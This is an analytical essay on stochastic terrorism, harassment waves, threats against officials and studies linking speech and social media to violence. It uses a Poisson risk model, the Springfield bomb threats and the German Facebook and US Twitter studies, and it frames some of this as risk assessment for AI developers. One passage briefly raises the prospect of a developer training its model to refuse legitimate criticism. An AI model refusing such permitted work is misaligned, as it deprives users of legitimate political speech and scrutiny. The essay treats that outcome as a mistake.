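Some attacks have no obvious speaker behind them. In 2022 a gunman in Buffalo, New York, killed ten people, most of them Black, and left a text full of references to the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory in which elites use migration to replace white populations. Commentators called the attack stochastic terrorism, although he credited no particular broadcaster or politician. Angove prefers the term "stochastic violence", partly because of such cases. He thinks the search for one guilty speaker distracts from the newspapers, parties and online forums that had made the ideas familiar.

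### Why the total is easier to predict than the attacker

A simple model puts numbers on the risk from a large audience. Suppose that N people see a message and that each has a small probability p of attacking the target in the following year. The expected number of attacks, written λ, is

λ = N × p

If the listeners decide independently, the number of attacks closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

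P(exactly k attacks) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). The chance of at least one attack is 1 − e^(−λ).

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five million people who saw the video of the clerk had a one in ten million chance of attacking her. Then λ is 0.5, and the chance of no attack is 61%, of exactly one 30%, and of two or more 9%. If 50 million people with the same chance of attacking her had seen the video, λ would be 5, and the chance of at least one attack would exceed 99%. The police could not have learned much in either case by assessing how dangerous a single viewer was.

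This holds even if listeners are not equally dangerous. If 100 of the five million each had a one in 200 chance of attacking and everyone else had none, λ would still be 0.5 and the results would barely change. The "random" attacker in the usual definitions is therefore random only to an observer who does not know who those 100 people are. Small Wars Journal's *The Buffalo Shooter, Stochastic Terrorism, and How to Counter It* calls the word "somewhat misleading" for far-right attackers like the one in Buffalo.

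Some writers overstate how predictable the total is. Angove quotes the researcher Kurt Braddock, who calls an eventual attack "a near certainty". In the Poisson model, a 95% chance of at least one attack requires λ to be about 3. That is six times the value in the clerk's example, where the most likely result is that nobody attacks. G2Geek's example has a much more violent audience, in which 30 of the 300,000 people who watch an al-Qaeda spokesman's video commit murder within a month. At that rate, a television host with two million viewers would lead to 200 murders a month.

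The model also leaves out what would have happened without the message. If the clerk was already a hate figure, the same five million people might have produced 0.4 expected attacks anyway, and the video would have added only 0.1. A forecast of the total could then be accurate even though the video had little effect. To support a claim about the effect of speech, researchers have to show that it increases p, and by how much.

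### What evidence could contradict the model

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, but terrorism counts often do not. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2025), a paper on forecasting attacks, reviews earlier work that used models designed for counts with a variance above the mean. It also describes "self-exciting" models, in which one attack temporarily makes others more likely, and data with long quiet periods followed by sudden surges. Copycats could produce this pattern, but so could a war or an election that angered many people at once. For the same average number of attacks, clustering tends to produce more years with none and more years with several. An assessor who relied on the Poisson formula would then underestimate the chance of a year with several attacks.

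Woo expected the very largest attacks to depart from the formula in the other direction. After one succeeds, governments tighten security, and a patient organisation waits until they relax. In his simplified model, successful attacks happen at rate U while security is loose and never while it is strict, and strict security lapses at rate V. The long-run frequency of attacks is UV/(U + V). If loose security lasts an average of one year before an attack, and strict security an average of four, attacks happen once every five years on average.

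Both problems concern how attacks affect one another, and a better formula could deal with them. The claim that demonisation causes violence could fail in more serious ways. Researchers might find that demonised targets were attacked as often as similar, equally well-known targets whom nobody had vilified. Violence might have started to rise before the hostile speech did, which would suggest that both had a shared cause. Attackers might also have heard no more of the speech than other people with similar politics and habits.

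One target is never enough for such a test. With λ at 0.5, a year without an attack is the most likely outcome under the model, so it can't show that the prediction is wrong. But if researchers followed 20 demonised officials, each with a predicted λ of 0.5, they would expect about ten attacks. If they saw none, the prediction would have failed badly, because the chance of that result would be roughly one in 22,000.

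Amman and Meloy's definition makes a test of this kind impossible, because it treats the process as complete only once violence has occurred. Suppose two broadcasters make the same accusations to audiences of the same size, and by chance only one of their targets is attacked. Only that broadcast counts as part of a case of stochastic terrorism, although both were equally dangerous when they went out. A researcher who collected only such cases would find that violence followed every broadcast, and would learn nothing about how often the same language led to no violence.

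Working backwards from an attack also makes it too easy to find a speaker to blame, because many attackers follow politics closely and almost any well-known target has harsh critics. The encyclopaedia article *Stochastic terrorism* summarises the forensic engineer Bart Kemper's complaint that people who use the term often offer no quantitative evidence of causation. Without such evidence, the label only records that hostile speech came before an attack and does not explain why the attack happened.

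### Two attackers and the people who inspired them

In 2010 Byron Williams armed himself and set out to kill people at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Tides Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that funds progressive causes. Highway patrol officers stopped him for erratic driving and caught him after a shootout. In 2014 a jury convicted him on all counts, and he was sentenced to 401 years. Glenn Beck, then a Fox News host, had attacked Tides on air 29 times in the 18 months before the shootout. According to G2Geek, Williams called Beck his "schoolteacher". Hamm and Spaaij, as cited by Angove, add that Williams named Beck as his "primary source" for some of his beliefs about the two organisations.

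Few attackers identify their inspiration so clearly. Williams's statements are good evidence that Beck's programme influenced his choice of target, but weaker evidence that he would not have set out to attack anyone if he had never watched it.

Two years later Floyd Corkins, a gay rights activist, attempted mass murder at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group in Washington. He chose it because the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism, had listed it among anti-gay groups and marked its headquarters on a "Hate Map". Corkins also planned to smear his victims with sandwiches from Chick-fil-A, a chain that activists were boycotting because its chief executive opposed same-sex marriage. The Family Research Council called the Law Center reckless. Hamm and Spaaij discuss the case as an example of stochastic terrorism without saying whether they agree with the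 Council.

In both cases, someone with a large audience described an organisation as harmful, and a stranger targeted it for that reason. Anyone who wants to count Beck's broadcasts but not the Law Center's list needs a principled difference between them. Otherwise the definition will also cover a newspaper that accurately reports that a factory is poisoning a river, if a reader then shoots the manager. The writers who shaped the term disagree about what the difference should be.

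| Account | What must the speaker intend or know? | Must the speech be false or misleading? | Must an attack have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2Geek, 2014 version | The speech must be deliberate or reckless | No | Not stated |
| Hamm and Spaaij | Unclear | No | Not stated |
| Amman and Meloy | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Angove | Left open | Yes | Yes |

In practice, political loyalty often decides when people call speech stochastic terrorism. Charles Cooke of the conservative magazine *National Review* cited the plot to assassinate Justice Brett Kavanaugh to argue that people who accuse Republicans of stochastic terrorism apply the term hypocritically.

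### Must the speaker intend or foresee violence?

Requiring intent would keep the term narrow. Angove sees the appeal of this, because "terrorist" is a damaging word and governments could use a loose definition against minorities, academics and journalists. He considers a "soft" version of the requirement from the terrorism scholar Richard Jackson, which counts people as intending any outcome they can be reasonably assured will follow from their actions.

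The rare-event model makes that version hard to apply, because a speaker who creates a 39% chance of an attack cannot be reasonably assured that one will follow. Recklessness, which G2Geek added to the definition in 2014, fits better, because a person can be reckless about something that will probably not happen. It can also take account of what the speaker learns. G2Geek argues that a broadcaster who finds out that a fan has shot someone and carries on as before is more to blame than one who has had no warning.

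Amman and Meloy's definition of stochastic terrorism does not require the speaker to intend or foresee violence, so it covers speakers ranging from the naive to those who fully hope for violence. This makes sense for psychologists studying how a listener comes to attack, since the listener responds to the words and cannot see the speaker's motives. The definition works much less well as a basis for accusation, because it applies the word "terrorism" to the effects of speech by people who had no idea that anyone might be hurt.

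A developer that required intent would count attacks only when a user of its model wanted violence. That would match the usual meaning of misuse, but it would leave out a user who believes a false accusation and asks the model for a hundred versions of it. A foresight test would include this user if there were warning signs, such as earlier threats against the accused clerk. If the developer required neither intent nor foresight, it would count all the expected violence and would not have to guess at anyone's motives.

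### Must the speech be false?

Angove proposes calling an attack stochastic terrorism only if its inspiration involved "false or misleading demonisation of the attack's target". He asks readers to imagine left-wing campaigners speaking to frightened workers. If the campaigners accurately describe how employers exploit labour, he thinks nobody could call their words inflammatory, even if a listener later attacks. But if they invent stories of bosses beheading workers, or describe the bosses as animals or a different species, they make violence easier. The condition protects whistle-blowers, climate scientists and civil rights protesters, who all portray some organisation as a threat.

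Angove himself raises the objection that somebody has to decide what is true. He replies that people can recognise misleading demonisation in practice, much as they notice when a salesman is cheating them, and that his purpose is mainly theoretical. This reply does not settle the Corkins case, because "hate group" is partly a factual description and partly a moral judgement, and the Family Research Council rejects the label. Angove's condition clears the Law Center only for someone who already accepts its assessment of the Council.

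Accurate speech can also be dangerous. If the footage of the clerk were real and showed her destroying ballots, it might provoke as many threats as the fake and make an attack just as likely. A developer that counted only false material would record a serious risk from the fake but none from the real footage. It would also have to judge the truth of political claims on a very large scale, which many people would not trust a technology company to do.

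In a risk assessment, the developer can avoid this problem by counting the expected violence from both videos and treating blame separately. Including an accurate exposé in the total does not mean that anyone should suppress it, because the public also benefits from learning about fraud. A company might still look only at the harm and train its model to refuse requests for legitimate criticism. Reporting separate figures for fabricated and accurate material would make that mistake easier to spot, at least when the facts are clear.

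## Harassment waves and floods of threats

The clerk has already received 20,000 hostile messages and 400 threats, though nobody has physically attacked her. Most of the senders will never go near her. A harassment wave can do serious damage without any violence, and it can form without a leader or a plan.

### How a wave builds

In 2021 Alice Marwick, who studies communication at the University of North Carolina, published a model of how such waves begin and why people join them. She interviewed 28 people who had experienced online harassment and nine members of the teams that handle abuse at social media companies. She argues that participants are punishing someone they believe has broken a moral rule, and that the punishment reinforces the rule. She calls this morally motivated networked harassment.

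A wave starts with an accusation. One of Marwick's interviewees, an Asian American musician she calls Elise, had joined others in criticizing a white-owned Chinese restaurant that advertised its food as a "clean" alternative. Elise's accusers said she was the racist and was trying to put a hard-working owner out of business.

Next, an account with a large following (the amplifier) passes the accusation to people who share its values but know nothing about the target. Elise received hundreds of attacks over several days. Large progressive accounts had also shared her posts, and she worried that their followers would attack the restaurant's owner, so the same few posts could have set off waves against both of them. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, notes that amplifiers often gather the crowd on purpose but sometimes do it unwittingly.

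Some waves then reach the target's home and job. Participants may publish the target's address or family details (doxing), make a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to the house (swatting), circulate a fake sexual image, which AI now makes easy to create, or ask an employer to fire the target. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges demand greater security amid escalating threats*, Donald Trump complained online about a judge's ruling, and his supporter Laura Loomer then posted a photograph of the judge's daughter to 1.7 million followers and misrepresented the daughter's work.

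Strangers have also sent unordered pizzas to the homes of scores of federal judges, according to ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026). Some orders were in the name of Daniel Anderl, the son of Judge Esther Salas. A gunman posing as a deliveryman killed him at her home in 2020. The pizza itself is harmless, but a judge who receives one in his name learns that a stranger knows the judge's address and is alluding to the murder.

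These steps can come in a different order. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a federal judge who received more than 700 threatening phone calls after ruling on an immigration case. Someone had already posted the floor plan of the judge's home online.

### Why participants feel justified

Marwick draws on psychological research which found that people share morally outraged posts partly to show which group they belong to. A hostile message then both punishes the target and shows the sender's loyalty to their own side. Neither requires instructions, so thousands of followers can read the same accusation, draw the same conclusion and each write to the target without coordinating.

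People can feel justified in harassing someone who has broken no law. After a Minnesota dentist legally killed a lion in Zimbabwe, strangers sent him death threats and somebody sprayed "lion killer" on his house. Marwick thinks the participants were sincerely angry about trophy hunting. Some victims of harassment reason the same way. One of her interviewees opposed death threats and publishing home addresses, but thought that people who march in white supremacist rallies should be afraid of their employers finding out.

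It is less clear whether moral outrage causes the harassment or only excuses it. Another interviewee, a writer who campaigns against prejudice towards fat people, had long been a target of abuse when she asked her readers for donations. Members of a hostile forum then tried to work out how many hours she worked and how much of the money she spent on coffee, to show that she was cheating her donors. In her case the hostility came before the moral argument. Marwick tried to recruit people who had harassed others, but none came forward. Her account of their motives therefore depends on what targets and company staff told her, which cannot settle the question.

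Marwick found harassment by the left, the right and nonpolitical groups, such as fans of a novel. She also argues that women, minorities and people who challenge social norms face more of it, and that researchers have studied left-wing harassment too little.

### Organised brigades and unorganised crowds

Schoenebeck, a researcher at the University of Michigan, describes networked harassment as an attack that someone coordinates. Some waves fit this description, such as brigades, in which an organiser picks the target, hands out contact details and may supply the wording. Good Morning America reported that Chief Justice John Roberts warned of grassroots campaigns to bombard judges' offices with threatening messages.

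The members of other crowds have nothing in common except the account they follow. One of Marwick's interviewees pointed out that Twitter's staff might recognise harassment if one person sent her 50 insults, but that usually one popular account posted a single insult and 50 of its followers then each sent their own.

In many waves, a small group prepares the material and a larger crowd joins in. Anita Sarkeesian, who made videos about women in computer games, said that her detractors spread falsehoods about her on forums to provoke rage and recruit others. The material included fabricated pictures and social media posts, all of which the recruits may have believed.

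These differences are hard for a target to see from their inbox. If the clerk's 20,000 messages came from 20,000 people, many strangers are angry with her, and one of them might be dangerous. If 50 people sent 400 messages each, or used AI agents to do it, she has a few obsessive enemies. A platform can break up a brigade by removing its organiser, but that remedy doesn't work on an unorganised crowd.

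### Whether harm grows in step with volume

At ten seconds per message, the clerk would need about 56 hours to read them all. Most are legal, but she can't safely ignore them, because a few may come from people who intend to carry out their threats.

Jack McConnell, the chief federal judge in Rhode Island, had a similar problem in 2025 after he blocked a freeze on federal aid. His court received more than 400 abusive voicemails, as Johnson (2025), in *Federal judges facing threats after ruling against the Trump administration speak out*, reported, and about half a dozen of them were credible death threats. That is roughly 1.5%. If every message has the same independent chance q of being a credible threat, the chance of at least one among n messages is

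1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1.5%, the chance is 14% for ten messages, 78% for 100 and 99.8% for 400. Measured this way, the harm rises quickly at first and then levels off, because by the four-hundredth message the target almost certainly has good reason to be afraid. But reading time keeps growing in proportion to the number of messages.

Some harms happen all at once. A single message may be enough to make a person resign or move house. The writer who campaigns for fat people received hundreds of insults a day, but she was very worried by a post from someone who had seen her at her local supermarket and encouraged others nearby to look for her. The judge whose floor plan appeared online built a safe room. People presumably reach the point of taking such steps at different times, so the average harm across many victims could rise smoothly even if the harm to each victim rose suddenly.

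Research on victims does not show which pattern is most common. Nieman Lab, summarising Marwick, says that speed and volume do the most damage. But one of Marwick's interviewees described her experience as both very mild, by the standards of harassment, and very traumatic. Marwick recruited people who already considered themselves harassed, so her sample probably excludes anyone who received 500 insults and wasn't bothered by them. A better survey would ask a random sample how many messages they received, over how many days and with what threats, and then compare how the messages affected them.

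The answer affects what moderation can achieve. If a platform deleted half of the messages sent to the clerk at random, she would have half as much to read, but about 200 threats would remain and she might be just as likely to resign.

### The Springfield bomb threats

In September 2024 a false rumour about Haitian immigrants led to a flood of bomb threats in Springfield, Ohio. The city has about 60,000 people, and an estimated 20,000 Haitians had moved there since the pandemic. Early that month a resident posted in a private Facebook group about a neighbour's story of cruelty to a cat. Her post was a fourth-hand account, according to Scripps News' *How memes helped fuel an unfounded rumor about Haitians eating pets*. She later said she had no first-hand knowledge of the story and regretted the post. "It just exploded into something I didn't mean to happen," she said, as quoted in the New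 York Daily News' *Springfield woman behind pet-eating rumors repeated by Trump admits claims are false* (2024).

A user of X posted a screenshot of her message on 5 September. The next day the account End Wokeness posted it too, and that post got 4.9 million views, according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. A post by the conservative activist Charlie Kirk got 3.9 million views, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *How false claims about dead cats became Trump campaign fodder*, and Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. spread the story further. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, repeated it on 9 September, and Donald Trump did so on 10 September in a presidential debate watched by 67 million television viewers. City officials had found no credible report of immigrants harming pets.

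New Lines Magazine's *The origins of Trump's Ohio pets conspiracy* found that most of the false-news sites carrying the story linked to at least one post by End Wokeness. The audience may still have thought that the story had many independent sources.

The bomb threats began within two days of the debate. On 12 September the authorities evacuated City Hall and several other public buildings. The next day they evacuated two elementary schools and kept a middle school closed, as WYSU's *More bomb threats again close several Springfield buildings, schools evacuated* (2024) reported. By 16 September Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican who had denounced the rumour, had counted at least 33 threats. ABC News' *Ohio town cancels cultural festival after furor over Haitians* quotes him as saying all of them were hoaxes. He sent dozens of state troopers to search the city's 18 school buildings every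 morning, and the city cancelled its annual festival of diversity, arts and culture. In BG Independent News' *Gov. Mike DeWine dispatches Ohio State Highway Patrol troopers to Springfield schools*, a local superintendent described lower attendance and "a high level of fear".

Most of the callers may never have believed the rumour. On 16 September DeWine's office said that many of the threats came from overseas, and a day later officials said the "vast majority" did. ABC News' *What to know about the threats in Springfield, Ohio, after false claims* notes that they did not name the country or explain how they knew. DeWine's press secretary told the Washington Examiner (*DeWine declines to reveal foreign adversary behind Springfield bomb threats*) that the dispute had given America's adversaries a subject to exploit. If these accounts are right, the Poisson model of a large audience with a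 few dangerous listeners describes Springfield poorly. A handful of people abroad could have made most of the threats, using the rumour mainly to choose where a hoax would cause the most trouble.

In February 2025 the city, its officials and some residents sued an organised group, the neo-Nazi Blood Tribe, which they accuse of intimidating Haitians and their supporters between July and September 2024. According to WYSO (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the bomb threats followed the group's harassment and that the group then targeted particular residents. The plaintiffs want compensation for extra security, which cost thousands of dollars according to *Springfield, Ohio, Sues Neo-Nazi Group, Saying It Intimidated Haitians*. This figure leaves out the troopers' time, the lost school days and the cancelled festival. But even a generous estimate of those costs would be far below the $1 billion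 in SB 53, and the hoaxes injured nobody.

### Threats against American officials

Two American police forces publish regular counts of threats. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* (2026) covers federal judges, and the U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026) covers members of Congress, their families and their staff. The Marshals count by fiscal year, which starts in October, and the Capitol Police by calendar year.

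| Year | Threats to federal judges | Judges threatened | Capitol Police cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 | 7,501 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 | 8,008 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 | 9,474 |
| 2025 | 564 | 396 | 14,938 |
| 2026, to 15 June | 347 | 266 | – |

The Capitol Police figure, which includes concerning statements and behaviour as well as threats, rose by 58% in 2025. The force had been encouraging congressional offices to report more, which may explain part of the rise. Threats to judges peaked in 2023. If they had continued at the pace of the first eight and a half months of fiscal 2026, the year would have ended with about 490, fewer than the year before.

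Other measures of the danger to judges have gone up. ABC News cites a report by the agency that runs the federal courts showing a 57% rise in "security incidents of significant concern" in the year to September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Report Increased Security Needs Due to Rising Threats* (2026) reports that 93 judges needed enhanced security in May 2026, up from 67 in April 2025. These figures are compatible with the Marshals' count if each threatened judge now faces more serious trouble, but a change in what officials record could also explain them.

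The Secret Service, which guards the president, had handled 10,000 threat-related cases in 2026 by July, according to ABC News' *Off the charts* (2026). Graham (2026), in *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says*, reported in October that threats against the people the agency protects full-time were up by more than 40% on the previous year. These counts don't include local officials like the clerk. Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* investigation that did include state and local government, and found thousands of violent threats to elected officials between 2024 and August 2026.

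Threats reach both parties. The Capitol Police say so of Congress, and Michigan Public (2025) reports the same of federal judges.

### Why a threat without an attack is still a harm

Neither police force's published count shows how many threats ended in an attack. Axios' *Threats against members of Congress skyrocketed in 2025* (2026) reported that a man sprayed Representative Ilhan Omar with an unknown liquid from a syringe in January 2026, days after someone punched Representative Maxwell Frost in the face. But attacks are very rare compared with threats. Even if ten of the Capitol Police's 14,938 cases in 2025 had ended in an attack, that would be about one in 1,500. That rate is also a poor measure of a target's total risk, because some attackers give no warning.

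Prosecutions are uncommon too. Roberts counted more than 1,000 serious threats against federal judges over five years, and more than 50 people charged. But the number of people federally charged with threatening public officials more than tripled in a decade, to 126 in 2025, according to a CBS News investigation summarised in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The price of public life*.

A threat does harm because the target has to act before knowing whether it is real. A head teacher who puts the chance of a real bomb at one in 10,000 will still clear the school, and most parents would want that. The caller can therefore close a school with a phone call. An assessment that counted only deaths and injuries would count no harm from Springfield's bomb threats.

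### Withdrawal from public life

Harassment can also drive people out of public debate. Elise told Marwick that she now rarely posts about racism, sexism or politics, and the writer who campaigns for fat people has mostly stopped writing in public. Marwick cites a study in which more than half of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves online to avoid harassment. A wave may therefore also silence people who only saw it happen to someone else.

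The best recent evidence about officials comes from *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026), for which researchers at New York University and Berkeley interviewed 34 federal judges appointed by presidents of both parties. One judge, afraid for their family, spent nearly an hour considering a different ruling before making the one the law required. None of the published accounts describes a judge who gave in, though a judge who had would have strong reasons not to tell an interviewer.

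Threats may harm the recruitment of judges more than their rulings. Judge Nancy Abudu, quoted in The Law Reporters' *Threats Against Judges' Families Are Undermining Trust and Confidence*, said that threats had not intimidated judges into abandoning the law but were close to discouraging people from joining the bench.

Federal judges are probably harder to drive out than most officials, since the Marshals protect them and district and appeals judges have jobs for life. The clerk has neither advantage. Interviews with people in office also miss those who have resigned and those who decided not to apply. Researchers could look for them by comparing counties where election officials received many threats with similar counties where they received few, counting the resignations and candidates in each.

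## How strongly speech and platforms raise violence

Comparisons between counties can mislead. In 2019 three political scientists reported that counties that had hosted one of Donald Trump's 275 campaign rallies in 2016 later had 226% more hate incidents than counties that had not. Two critics then applied the same method to Hillary Clinton's rallies and found an even larger effect. Their result helps explain why the best research on speech and violence relies on accidents, such as an internet outage, that changed what people saw for reasons unrelated to their prejudices.

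### The dispute over Trump's rallies

Good Authority's *Counties that hosted a 2016 Trump rally saw a 226 percent increase* linked the rallies to hate crimes by matching them to a map of incidents kept by the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation. Vox, the Associated Press and CNN reported on the research, according to The Daily Signal's *Media Hyped 'Wrong' Study Linking Trump Rallies To Hate Crimes*. Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton, two Harvard researchers, did not have the original data or code, so they collected each variable again and repeated the analysis before examining Clinton's rallies.

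In Reason's *No, Trump Rallies Didn't Increase Hate Crimes by 226 Percent*, Lilley and Wheaton attributed the apparent increase to population. Candidates hold rallies where many people live, and places with more people have more crime. Orange County, California, with 3.19 million residents, had two Trump rallies and five reported hate incidents. At the same rate per resident, Orange County, Indiana, with 19,840 residents, would be expected to have 0.03 incidents, whether or not Trump visited. Once Lilley and Wheaton controlled for county population, they could no longer distinguish the effect of Trump's rallies from zero.

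A made-up country shows how large the error can be. It has 100 large counties with ten incidents each and 500 small ones with one each. A candidate holds rallies in half of the large counties and a tenth of the small ones, and the rallies have no effect.

| | Large counties (10 incidents each) | Small counties (1 incident each) | Average incidents per county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally | 50 | 50 | 5.5 |
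| No rally | 50 | 450 | 1.9 |

Counties with a rally have 189% more incidents on average. If a researcher compares large counties only with other large counties, the difference disappears.

Percentages also exaggerate changes in small numbers. As PolitiFact pointed out, a rise from one hate crime to three is an increase of 200%, and a slight change in how the police record crimes could produce it.

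Lilley and Wheaton did not prove that the rallies were harmless, since an estimate indistinguishable from zero may still be compatible with a moderate effect. The original researchers, Feinberg, Branton and Martinez-Ebers, later published a different comparison. *The Trump Effect* counted incidents shortly before and after the rallies and concluded that the rallies had increased them. A county's population is about the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the change. But a rally also brings reporters and activists, who may notice incidents that would otherwise go unrecorded, and tension may have been rising anyway as the election approached. The count includes white-supremacist propaganda, so more incidents need not mean more violence.

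A separate team at the University of Pennsylvania studied assaults in cities of at least 200,000 people. Penn Medicine reported that cities had 2.3 more assaults than average on the day of a Trump rally and no increase on the day of a Clinton rally. The team examined 31 Trump rallies and 38 Clinton rallies and controlled for weather and holidays, according to WHYY's *Where Trump appeared in 2016, assaults followed, Penn researchers say*. This is better evidence that something about Trump's rallies led to violence. However, some of the increase may have come from fights at the rallies, where Trump's supporters were sometimes the attackers and sometimes the victims. Stochastic terrorism is a different process, in which a listener attacks the person the speaker demonised.

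### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and thousands of attacks on them followed. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) covers 3,335 incidents across 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. Two-thirds were damage to refugee homes, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

To measure hostile attention, they counted the weekly posts containing the German word for "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. To measure exposure, they estimated the share of each town's residents who were active on that page. They then tested whether attacks rose more in towns with greater exposure during weeks with many posts. Because this method looks at changes within each town, a town's size or lasting political leanings cannot create the result the way population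 did for the rallies. The method also removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally in a given week.

Müller and Schwarz compared two towns one standard deviation apart in their use of the AfD's Facebook page, roughly the difference between Bochum and Hannover. Attacks rose more in the town with higher use between weeks of low and high posting, and the extra rise equaled 35% of the average rate of attacks. The AfD's share of the vote did not predict a similar rise, so the measure of Facebook use was probably not just reflecting support for the party.

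The number of people in a town who used the AfD's Facebook page could still have been a proxy for something else. On New Year's Eve 2015, groups of men sexually assaulted women in Cologne, and both anti-refugee posts and attacks on refugees then increased. If the news angered people most in towns that happened to have many users of the page, attacks would have risen more there even without Facebook.

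Müller and Schwarz therefore studied internet and Facebook outages. They identified 313 cases of a municipality having a severe internet outage in a given week. In those weeks attacks were about 70% below the average, and the link between national posting and local violence disappeared. It also disappeared during eight nationwide Facebook outages. This is hard to explain if the attacks were merely causing the posts, because cutting off the internet would then have reduced the posts but not the attacks.

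The outage test's weakness is that it covers little violence. The whole data set has about one incident for every 149 municipality-weeks, so at the average rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain only about two. A couple more or fewer incidents could change the estimate considerably. Müller and Schwarz checked whether chance could explain the result by generating 500 sets of random outages, and 97% of these gave a weaker result than the real outages. Pure chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

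The economist Tyler Cowen criticised an earlier draft in Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018). He quoted its finding that outages by themselves did not consistently reduce attacks, which differs from the 70% fall in the 2019 version. He also objected to the draft's measure of general Facebook use, which was based on fans of the chocolate spread Nutella, because the researchers had located only 21,915 of them across more than 4,000 municipalities. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the measure was only meant to give a sense of genuine Facebook use. In the 2019 version, the researchers used it to check their results based on users of the AfD page.

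Cowen also suggested that even if outages do prevent attacks, Facebook may have been a way of organising them, as the telephone might once have been, and not a source of hatred. This is harder to dismiss than his other suggestion because an outage cuts off inflammatory posts and group chats together, so the test cannot separate their effects. Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spread sentiments that had many other causes and pushed some people into acting on them, not that it created the hostility. In the published paper, Müller and Schwarz (2021) added that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports, which fits their account but does not rule out Cowen's.

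Cowen also thought that newspapers had chosen the wrong number. They repeated that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above average, but the researchers had also told the *New York Times* that the effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. This figure is an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure, and it is a much better measure of Facebook's overall contribution.

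### Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States

Anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States doubled after the 2016 presidential primaries, and most of the increase came from counties with many Twitter users. Those counties might also have had more Muslim residents, or differed in other ways. Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, therefore looked for a cause of high Twitter use that was unrelated to attitudes to Muslims, and used South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, where Twitter first became popular in March 2007. Festival followers who joined that month helped spread Twitter in their home counties, which still had more users years later.

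For comparison, Müller and Schwarz used counties where followers of the festival had joined Twitter before it took place. These counties had similar populations and Twitter users but did not get the same boost in Twitter use. They estimated that one standard deviation more Twitter use led to a 32% larger increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes once Trump's campaign had begun. Before the campaign, hate crimes had followed the same trend in both groups of counties. They also found no link between Twitter use and changes in property crimes such as car theft, which they would have expected if the festival counties were becoming more lawless overall.

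The method depends on festival-goers' home counties having no other reason to react differently to Trump, and only 155 counties received the boost. The study also relies on FBI figures, which include only crimes that local police recognised and reported as hate crimes. If Twitter made victims more willing to go to the police, recorded crime would rise without any more attacks. A national survey suggests that victims became slightly less likely to report hate crimes after 2015, but it has no figures for individual counties.

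Müller and Schwarz also tried to isolate the effect of Trump's own messages. Anti-Muslim hate crimes rose and fell with his tweets about Muslims, but a terrorist attack could have caused both. To address this, they looked at the days he played golf. On the 92 days in 2017 when he probably played, he sent about as many tweets as usual, but he averaged 0.22 tweets about Muslims per day, compared with 0.10 on other days. They found that hate crimes rose after golf days, peaking two days after the tweets. This is evidence that the tweets mattered, unless golf affects hate crime in some other way.

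Müller and Schwarz describe this part of their work as suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. It covers one year, in which they classed only 34 tweets as negative mentions of Muslims. The golf method also gave an effect about 18 times as large as the simple correlation between tweets and hate crimes. They suggest that Trump may have tweeted about Muslims at times when hostility was otherwise low, which would make the simple correlation understate the effect. The small sample could also have inflated the golf estimate.

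The daily figures also don't show whether there were more crimes in total. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, point out that hostile posts may affect only the timing of hate crimes. Someone who was already going to vandalise a mosque that month might do it the day after an angry tweet. They make the same objection to the German study of Facebook posts. Researchers have to follow places for years to find out whether a platform increases violence overall.

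### VK in Russia and radio in Rwanda

Bursztyn and colleagues did this for VK, the Russian equivalent of Facebook. Pavel Durov founded it in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and most of the first users were his fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home also joined early, so cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years had more VK users long afterwards. Because these cities might have been unusual, the researchers controlled for how many students each city had sent several years earlier and later.

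They then compared hate crimes between 2007 and 2015, using records from the Russian monitoring group SOVA. On average, they found no consistent effect of VK, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city had been before VK existed, which they measured by the 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party. In the city with the strongest support for Rodina, 10% more VK use led to 21.7% more hate crime. Where the party had almost no support, the effect was close to zero.

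Hate crimes may have been more likely to reach SOVA's records if people discussed them on VK. In that case, VK should have mattered most in small cities with few newspapers, but the estimated effect grew when Bursztyn and colleagues left out the smaller cities. They also looked at 2004 to 2006, before VK could have had any influence, and found no significant increase in the cities that later used it most. The records for those years are incomplete, so this check is less reassuring.

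In 2018 the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 Russians about their attitudes. People may lie to be polite when asked directly whether they dislike other ethnic groups, so the researchers gave them a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. In such a survey, half the sample might get a list with the hostile statement and half a list without it. The difference in the average count shows what share of people agree with the statement, without revealing any individual's answer. By this method 38% were hostile to some ethnic groups, compared with 33% who admitted it when asked directly. Greater use of VK increased hidden hostility but not admitted hostility, so an assessor who relied on ordinary opinion polls could miss the change.

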